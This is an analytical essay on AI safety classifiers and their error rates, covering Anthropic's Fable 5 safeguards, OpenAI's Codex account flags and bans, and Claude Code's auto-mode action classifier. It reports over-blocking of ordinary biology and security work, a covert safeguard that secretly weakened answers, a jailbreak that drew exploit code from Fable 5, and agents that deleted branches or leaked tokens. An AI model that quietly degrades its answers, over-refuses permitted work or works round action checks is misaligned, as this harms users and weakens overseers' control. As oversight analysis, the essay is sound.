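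Complaints from the first week suggest that biologists often triggered the safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports first-hand that typing "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the settings "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

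Independent testers counted tasks instead of sessions and got much higher rates.

| What the tester counted | Share that triggered a safeguard | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| All user sessions | under 5% | Anthropic |
| Tasks in a general index of ten tests | about 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Long tasks for agents (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% | the test's evaluators |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% | Vals AI |

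The 35% figure is doubtful. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives pass rates of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. If every task falls into one of those two groups, only about 15% can have been diverted.

Vals AI's results show that the classifiers blocked some kinds of tasks much more often than others. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when answers from Opus 4.8 counted and 55.56% when a refusal counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

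Many of these blocks followed Anthropic's own rules, because the company had decided to block almost all biology, which covers questions such as "What is protein?" The system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". That description excludes harmless requests blocked on purpose, but *Redeploying Fable 5* applies the term to those requests. The usual definition includes all harmless requests that are blocked, whether by mistake or on purpose. Under the narrower definition, a company could report a low false-positive rate for a classifier that blocked an entire science.

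### A safeguard that users could not see

Under a further restriction, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch post. The restricted work included building systems to train large models across many machines, designing chips for machine learning and setting up the initial training of new language models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

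AI researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible.

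*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

This argument has some merit. An attacker can learn from a notice whether a particular wording got through, and enough attempts reveal roughly where the boundary lies. A developer who expects such probing has to set the boundary further from the material it wants to protect than it would without notices, and so blocks more harmless requests. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

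But the notice also lets an honest user know that something has gone wrong, so she can rephrase the request, complain or try another model. Without it, she may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best and build on it, and a researcher benchmarking the model will record a false score. Each hidden false positive therefore does more damage than a visible one, which offsets at least part of the gain from having fewer false positives.

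Hiding the safeguard also makes its errors harder to count, because people don't complain about a restriction they can't see. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested the claim of "very few false positives". The 0.03% estimate can't be used to check this claim, because it gives the share of traffic affected, not the share of those requests that came from competitors. On a service with 10 million requests a day, 0.03% would be 3,000 weakened answers a day.

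Secrecy may not have worked well against the intended targets either. A rival laboratory with its own tests could notice the difference by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's, but a student with a training script probably wouldn't notice it.

After the change, flagged requests on AI development went to Opus 4.8, like those on cybersecurity and biology, and API users received a reason for a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, a label names the model that wrote the replacement answer, according to Constellation Research. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. The notice lets users report a wrong block, but it doesn't by itself get them the answer they asked for.

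### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic immediately had to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes the controls to this technique. Anthropic doesn't quote the order or explain how officials weighed the risk, and it had an interest in presenting the finding as minor.

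Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the Amazon researchers got into the safety margin but not past it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong.

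If the comparison is right, attackers could get everything in the report elsewhere, even with Fable 5 withdrawn. The comparison doesn't show whether the same technique could have drawn out something worse, which an official reading the report on 12 June would have wanted to know. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence.

People made this decision, but its errors can be measured like a classifier's. The order used nationality as its test, which is a weak guide to who is likely to attack a computer system. Anthropic's systems could not apply that test, so the only fast enough way to comply was to shut the model off for everyone. Every US national who used Fable 5 lost access although the order did not cover them, which is a false-positive rate of 100% measured against the order's own target. Most of the foreign nationals who lost access were presumably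 harmless too.

The halt also harmed security, because organisations that use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software lost access to it too. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after a 19-day suspension.

Halting a service before reviewing the problem is much less attractive when the halt affects every user and the review takes weeks. With a few days' notice, Anthropic might have kept the model running for organisations that could vouch for their staff, or avoided a halt by blocking the reported technique, which it eventually did. The government would then have had to accept a few more days of exposure to a bypass whose reach nobody had established.

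### The classifier that came back with the model

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a retrained classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This detection rate applies only to that one known attack. Anthropic also warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure for the increase.

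On Anthropic's account of the risk, the classifier looks like a bad trade. The technique had produced only routine defensive work, so blocking it prevented little harm, but it gave programmers more false alarms. Closing this route into the margin may have made later, more serious bypasses harder. The greater benefit was probably political, since Anthropic developed the classifier with the government while the controls were still in force.

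Some users concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model itself. This was an understandable mistake, because a stricter classifier and a weaker model can look the same to someone who sees only the answers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside tester needed a day to find that the model was unchanged and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten passes on a third-hand report of a benchmark score about 10 points lower than in June, but that figure needs confirmation.

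### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should withdraw a model. Anthropic pointed out that neither companies nor governments had an agreed standard. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
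|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts significantly |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Widely known and available online |

The first two scores measure what an attacker gains, and the last two measure how soon that gain could lead to a real attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores low on capability gain. The other three scores are harder to estimate from Anthropic's account.

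Capability gain is measured relative to other tools, so the same jailbreak becomes less severe as freely available models improve. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal achieves little if equally good tools remain available. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores or what total would justify a halt, so two parties could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to switch the model off.

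Scoring a jailbreak also takes time, and there was little time in June. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastation in power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its speed will therefore depend on how quickly its staff can confirm a report, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme through which security researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks. A government that doubted a developer's scores would still have to test the jailbreak itself.

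Anthropic has since begun describing jailbreaks by severity in its safety claims. It reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether testers found less severe ones.

### Fewer biology blocks in August

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses. It consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised constitution. It then checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons.

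The change mostly helps people with everyday questions, such as students, doctors, and patients trying to understand a laboratory result. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5, so the remaining false positives inconvenience users somewhat less than before.

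Anthropic defends the remaining block by arguing that good and bad research can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A state weapons programme could present its work as ordinary research, so in these fields a classifier may be unable to tell the two apart from the wording of a request, however well engineers train it.

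In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is correct, a working virologist may have seen no improvement.

The August post also doesn't give a miss rate. If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, cutting biology fallbacks by 85% makes each remaining flag almost seven times as likely to be correct. If it misses more, some of the reduction came from letting harmful requests through. Anthropic's statement that the classifier "generally" triggers on the right material isn't enough to determine whether it misses more.

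### Fewer cybersecurity blocks since September

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar reduction in cybersecurity interventions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to do that. Anthropic still did not allow the model to write exploits, carry out penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) or scan compiled programs for flaws.

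According to the system card for Fable 5.1, its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, and Anthropic deliberately kept a wide margin because the model's cyber skills had grown. Paddo cites results from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, on which the lightly restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two are the same model. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in unrelated tasks. If so, false positives lowered Fable 5.1's score by about a twelfth. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes Fable 5.1 treating a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk, even though Fable had set up the cloud account.

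Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the total covers only those two subjects, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

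Combined, the announced reductions would leave about 16% of the earlier cybersecurity blocks and 9% of the biology blocks at launch. Both figures are rough because Anthropic measured the successive changes on different products and in different units. The cybersecurity figure also overstates the improvement if the "previous safeguards" were the July classifier, which had itself increased false alarms. Percentage reductions are hard to interpret without a starting rate, and the only public figure for that is June's "less than 5% of sessions".

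### Access for verified scientists

Anthropic is relying on vetting professional biologists rather than on judging their requests more accurately. At the June launch, it promised a small programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic developed this into the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By 1 September, the programme had enrolled its first participants, who use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Only a set of US organisations had access to the model at that point.

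By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A parallel Cyber Verification Program serves security teams. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When Anthropic introduced this rule in June, it argued that the records would help it detect complex attacks and find false positives. But the rule also led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, to withhold its private questions from Fable 5, which made one outside measurement of the model harder.

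Verifying users beforehand allows more time for the difficult judgment. A classifier must assess within moments whether a question about a toxin is legitimate, while a reviewer can take days to establish that the person asking works at a hospital. The classifier can then allow that person much more. But the attackers who most worry Anthropic, state programmes that disguise weapons work as ordinary research, are also best able to supply a convincing employer. And a legitimate scientist without a recognised institution may find it harder to prove who she is than to phrase a question that the public classifier will accept.

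## When flags attach to accounts

When a classifier wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer. If the company also adds up flags by account, the same mistake can affect later, unrelated work. OpenAI began doing this in Codex, its coding agent, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The model was the first OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. The company had no definite evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out, so it added monitors that could move users to the older GPT-5.2.

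### What counts as a flag in Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity monitor with the same two-tier design as the company's biology monitor. The first tier is set to catch at least 90% of material related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then sorts that material into three classes. These are low-risk dual use, which covers ordinary and educational security work; high-risk dual use, which covers activities such as large-scale scanning or complex exploitation; and harmful action against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords. The monitor flags the second and third classes.

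On difficult test items, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged, with a precision of 37.1%. It caught 88.8% of the model answers it should have flagged, with a precision of 24.1%, or about three false alarms for every correct flag. As with the biology monitor, neither precision figure applies to ordinary traffic, for which OpenAI gives no false-positive rate.

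Even a correct flag is weak evidence of harmful intent. A penetration tester hired to break into a client's network does high-risk dual-use work all day. Flagging her is correct under the monitor's definitions, although she has done nothing wrong. The classifier's error rate therefore leaves out many harmless people affected by the restrictions.

OpenAI had a good reason to look at accounts. Serious attacks take many steps, some of which look innocent. A monitor that misses some individual requests can also still catch a persistent user. If it has a 78% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, someone who makes ten of them will be flagged at least three times more than 99.9% of the time. The advantage is smaller against an attacker who can evade the monitor every time, and the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

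OpenAI records strikes against accounts and passes some cases to expert reviewers. It may issue a warning, restrict access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It concedes that account enforcement is "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and that false positives add to the review load, which can delay the discovery of real attackers.

### Downgrades that few users could see

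At launch, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line program showed users a notice when the service had rerouted their requests. In *Cyber Safety*, its documentation for these checks, OpenAI promised to add the notice to all other clients within days.

A user without the notice had to work out that the model had changed. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user describes Codex suddenly becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. He switched on detailed logging and found, in an entry from 12 February, that GPT-5.2 had answered. Codex left more of a trace than Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI research did four months later, but most people don't read logs, and a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex could easily have blamed that model for the older one's work.

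Some of the February flags may have come from a software fault. One commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. In its documentation from the launch period, OpenAI doesn't mention a fault and predicts only that the checks will affect "a very small portion of traffic". The length of the fault and the share of users affected are unconfirmed.

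Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users by early March, according to Fortune (2026), so even 1% of them would be about 16,000 people. The share of traffic affected is a poor guide to the share of users affected, because one flag on an account can downgrade everything its owner does next.

### From account checks to request checks

OpenAI said in the same documentation that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases". Suppose a harmless developer triggers one false alarm and then sends 500 more requests before anyone corrects it. A request-level check downgrades one answer, whereas an account-level check downgrades 501. Because its mistakes do more harm, the account-level check needs much stronger evidence before it acts.

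The change weakens security, because a check on single requests can't detect a campaign divided into harmless-looking steps. A service can avoid some of that loss by restricting only the flagged requests but still counting each user's flags, which human investigators can use to choose whom to review. A false alarm then does little damage unless the investigator also gets it wrong.

Account-level flags seem to have persisted well after February. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collects complaints from Codex's public issue tracker up to August. Users reported that a flag from one session carried over to unrelated ones, and that logging out did not clear it. Some had been doing routine work on storing passwords and access tokens. The complaints are unverified and come from people who had trouble, so we can't tell from them how common the trouble was.

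According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit developers' API access while it reviews suspicious activity that exceeds certain thresholds. The documentation, which now covers the later GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, doesn't disclose the thresholds.

If a developer attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, and its documentation includes no promise of human review beforehand. A company might have 5,000 harmless customers, each with a 0.01% chance per month of wrongly crossing the threshold. If any one of them can trigger a suspension of the whole organisation, and their errors are independent, the company has a 39% chance of losing access in a given month.

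A developer who wants OpenAI to restore access before "the 7-day period ends" has to contact support. The wording implies that the restriction lapses after a week if nobody acts. A week without access is an annoyance for a hobbyist, but a business whose product depends on the model might lose customers. OpenAI doesn't state how quickly it answers appeals.

Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain face an additional check on each request. This is a sensible adjustment, since a reviewer has less information when the company doesn't keep past conversations. But these customers are still subject to account-level limits.

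### Identity checks as the way back

In February, flagged Codex users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. Individuals could do this on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company turned to identity checks because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

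As with vetted biologists, a flag is weaker evidence against a verified user, so the service can tolerate more flags before it acts. Verification also deters people who don't want their name on record. But it makes harmless users correct the company's mistake, and some people have good reasons not to give identity documents to a software supplier. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme might not suit everyone and said it wanted very few users to need it.

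Verification didn't always solve the problem. The user in *Ask HN* reported that the downgrade came back even after he had verified himself. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* reports that wrongly flagged accounts were sometimes blocked from verification, so their owners could clear themselves only through support.

Trusted Access has since become part of Daybreak, an OpenAI programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration tests, and needs separate approval. In February, OpenAI had listed penetration testing among the uses Trusted Access supported.

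Red access allows far more advanced cybersecurity work than Blue. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue isn't meant for most of these tasks, so the 2.0% doesn't show that it fails defenders. But a penetration tester with only Blue access will get almost no more help with them than an ordinary user.

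### Two thousand requests and a strike limit

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for Codex, but Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for its weapons classifiers can stand in for one to show what happens when flags accumulate. Over 2,000 harmless requests, or 100 days at 20 a day, the formula for repeated decisions gives

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 63%

If errors are independent, nearly two thirds of harmless users would be flagged at least once. A company that restricted accounts on the first flag would soon restrict most of its regular customers.

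A service can restrict fewer harmless users by requiring several flags before it acts on an account. Under the same assumptions, 26% of harmless users get two or more flags in 2,000 requests, 8% get three or more, and 0.4% get five or more. This works only if flags expire, because otherwise harmless people who use the service a lot will eventually reach the limit. Over 10,000 requests, 88% of harmless users would get at least three flags.

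Classifiers wrongly flag some users more often than others. Suppose that 1% of users work in security, and that the classifier flags 4% of their harmless requests and 0.01% of everyone else's. The average false positive rate is still about 0.05%. The table shows the share of harmless users who reach each limit within 2,000 requests.

| Flags needed | Errors spread evenly | Ordinary users | Security professionals |
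|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | about 0.0002% | nearly 100% |

In this example, a limit of three strikes protects ordinary users very well but does not protect security professionals, who collect about 80 flags each. In a population of 1.6 million, about 16,000 security professionals would reach the limit, along with some 1,800 other people. Raising the limit to ten would protect practically all of the 1,800, but the 16,000 would still reach it.

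Later flags on an account add almost no information when they have the same cause as the first. Counting them as separate evidence makes the case against a security professional look stronger every day, even though nothing new has happened. A better rule would discount repeated flags for the same kind of work, or compare her with other people who do that work. Either approach would also make an attacker who imitates a professional somewhat harder to detect.

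### Banned for taking a television apart

By autumn 2026 some Codex users were reporting bans. Many of them used the agent for reverse engineering, figuring out how a program or device works by examining the finished product. Owners do this to repair gadgets, remove advertisements or check what data a device sends to its manufacturer, but attackers also do it to find weaknesses.

The first reports of bans date from 12 October, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media. One user said OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse" after he used Codex to examine Samsung televisions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported refusals when they asked it to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code), but no bans.

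Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer described the blocks as "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* identifies him as Tarun Gogineni and reports that he attributed the blocks to difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries. He also said that Codex permits reverse engineering and that nobody should lose an account just for doing it.

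This is good evidence that some of the bans were mistakes, since it comes from inside the company that imposed them. It doesn't show how many were mistakes. It also doesn't show that every complainant was innocent, because outsiders see only the user's account.

Wrongful blocks can also drive users to models that nobody monitors. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said similar restrictions encouraged him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. When a company loses such users to local models, its own traffic looks safer, but people can still do the same things.

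### What a reversed ban can tell

Companies that report on account enforcement can publish three numbers, namely how many accounts they banned, how many owners appealed and how many bans they reversed. The reversals are tempting to use as an error count, but a wrongful ban appears among them only if the owner appeals and the reviewer then recognises the mistake. With *W* for the number of wrongful bans, *a* for the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and *r* for the share of those appeals that succeed,

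reversals = *W* · *a* · *r*

Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, receives 4,000 appeals and reverses 200 bans. It could truthfully report that it reversed only 0.2% of its bans. If one in ten wrongly banned people appeals and reviewers recognise half of those cases, the company made 4,000 wrongful bans, or 4% of the total. The same figures would result from only 200 wrongful bans if everyone wrongly banned appealed and reviewers caught every mistake.

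Many people have little reason to appeal. Opening a new account may be quicker, and some never learn what they did wrong and so have nothing to argue against. Reviewers may also see the same classifier verdict that led to the ban and defer to it. (Reversals could overstate the errors only if reviewers restored many accounts that deserved their bans.)

The percentage is even harder to interpret because the total number of bans can include spam accounts. If 90,000 of the 100,000 banned accounts were spam accounts registered in bulk by a program, hardly any of their owners would appeal. The 200 reversals would then be 2% of the bans on real people, ten times the published 0.2%.

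The success rate of appeals, here 5%, can't reliably be applied to all bans either, because people who appeal are self-selected and may include both the most obviously innocent and the most persistent offenders. A company could get a sound estimate of the share of bans that are wrongful by having independent reviewers examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If they found 40 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the wrongful share would be about 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The reviewers would need enough of each account's history to judge it, and they would still disagree about some dual-use work.

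### Error reporting under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services above a minimum size to report at least once a year on their content moderation, which the Act defines to include suspending or closing a user's account. The reports must cover any use of automated moderation, including its purposes, safeguards, and indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Online platforms must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. The largest platforms report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

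The language breakdown is useful because an overall error rate can be low even when a classifier often errs in a less common language. A classifier that rarely errs in English may err often in Maltese, and the overall rate would hardly change because so few posts are in Maltese. A comparable breakdown for AI services would list error rates by profession or field of work.

The Act itself doesn't specify what the error rate is a fraction of. The hypothetical classifier that screened 10 million requests a day wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and about 99% of its flags were wrong. A provider could call either figure its error rate. It could also use the share of automated decisions later reversed on appeal, which would have all the problems of counting reversals. Two platforms' error rates therefore can't be compared unless both platforms explain how they calculated them.

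The Act also bars online platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, so a person becomes involved after the restriction has taken effect. The law was written mainly for services that store or spread what users post, and it is less clear how far it applies to a private session with a coding agent.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

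Enforcement against accounts can also fail by doing too little. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence, and the company banned it. Staff discussed whether to alert Canadian police, but OpenAI decided that the activity did not meet its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported the earlier decision later that month, and OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account but not referred it.

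The classifier worked as intended here, and people then decided whether to call the police. If the conversations gave enough reason to call, the staff made the error. That is hard to judge fairly now because anyone who reads the conversations knows what followed. The staff in 2025 had to compare this account with all the others that contained violent material and led to nothing.

The same base-rate problem applies to referrals. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the account owners later attack someone. Referring every case would give the police 9,998 false leads and two true ones. Judged by expected harm, that policy is justified if failing to refer an attacker is at least about 5,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. But a referral helps only if the police can act on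 it. If they could prevent one attack in ten, the ratio rises to about 50,000.

A needless referral to the police can do serious harm. An unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. People who write crime fiction or confide violent thoughts they will never act on would have reason to stop, and some of those who confide might have been better off talking. Police who receive thousands of weak leads may also overlook a strong one, just as OpenAI fears its own reviewers will overlook a real attacker among false alarms.

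A lower standard applied to fewer cases would avoid some of this. It is hard to show that a threat is "imminent" when the person may be months from acting. If the standard required only a credible threat, reviewers could refer someone who seems dangerous but has set no date. If trained reviewers could narrow the 10,000 accounts to 500 that included one of the two attackers, the police would receive one true lead in 500 instead of one in 5,000, but they would never hear about the other attacker.

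After a company bans someone without a referral, it can no longer see what that person does next, unless they return under another name and the company recognises them. Staff who choose this option should therefore assume that they will not get another chance to reconsider.

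## Claude Code's auto mode compared with human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. This classifier restricts what the agent can do, unlike the weapons and cybersecurity classifiers, which restrict what people can ask. Because users previously approved the same actions themselves, the classifier can be compared directly with human approval.

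On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Release 2.1.283 extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What the classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mishaps from the company's internal log. Agents had deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. These agents were working on the user's task, not an attacker's, but went further than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.

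Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Claude can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits. Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, shell commands, and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It first acts as a fast filter that answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model receives the same material again and reasons through the case before giving a verdict. Because both stages of this cascade use the same model and input, their mistakes are probably more alike than those of the probe and the separate classifier in Anthropic's weapons filter.

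The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool output because attackers can plant instructions there. The drawback is that if a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

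### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (n = 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (n = 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (n = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

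The second stage removes about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged, which more than doubles the miss rate.

The 17% miss rate is the most important number in the table and the least certain. It comes from nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often too. The false-positive rate is based on far more data, but all of it comes from Anthropic employees.

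In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

If 1 in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through one more dangerous action. Under the cost rule, the fast filter should therefore make the final decision only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. That ratio is plausible if a false block leads to one retry and a miss can destroy a company's database. But the filter alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions, and few people would leave such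 an agent running.

Under the same assumption, the classifier would make about five false blocks for every correct one, even with both stages.

### Why a false block has to be cheap

An agent on a long task can easily take 200 actions that need checking. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives it a 55% chance of at least one false block.

If every block ended the session, more than half of tasks with 200 harmless actions would fail because of a mistake by the classifier. Anthropic instead has auto mode deny the action and let the agent continue. The refusal includes a reason and instructs the agent to look for a safer way rather than try to get around the block. A false block then usually leads to one retry, so a task of this length needs 0.8 retries on average.

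Gusto, a payroll software company, found at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would produce the same 10% if each session had 26 checked actions, all harmless.

Retrying makes a dangerous action more likely to get through. At a miss rate of 17%, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. Anthropic therefore limits retries. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops until the user decides how to proceed. If it is running unattended, the process ends.

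If false alarms were independent, the chance of three blocks in a row causing a handover would be about 1 in 80,000 in a session of 200 harmless actions. But an agent often retries a blocked command in a slightly different form, and the classifier blocks it again for the same reason. Most handovers will therefore come from an agent repeatedly attempting the same blocked action, whether or not the block was correct. Harmless work will also eventually reach the limit of 20 blocks. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, that takes about 5,000 checked actions on average, which is a lot for one session but possible for an agent that runs for days.

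### Approval fatigue

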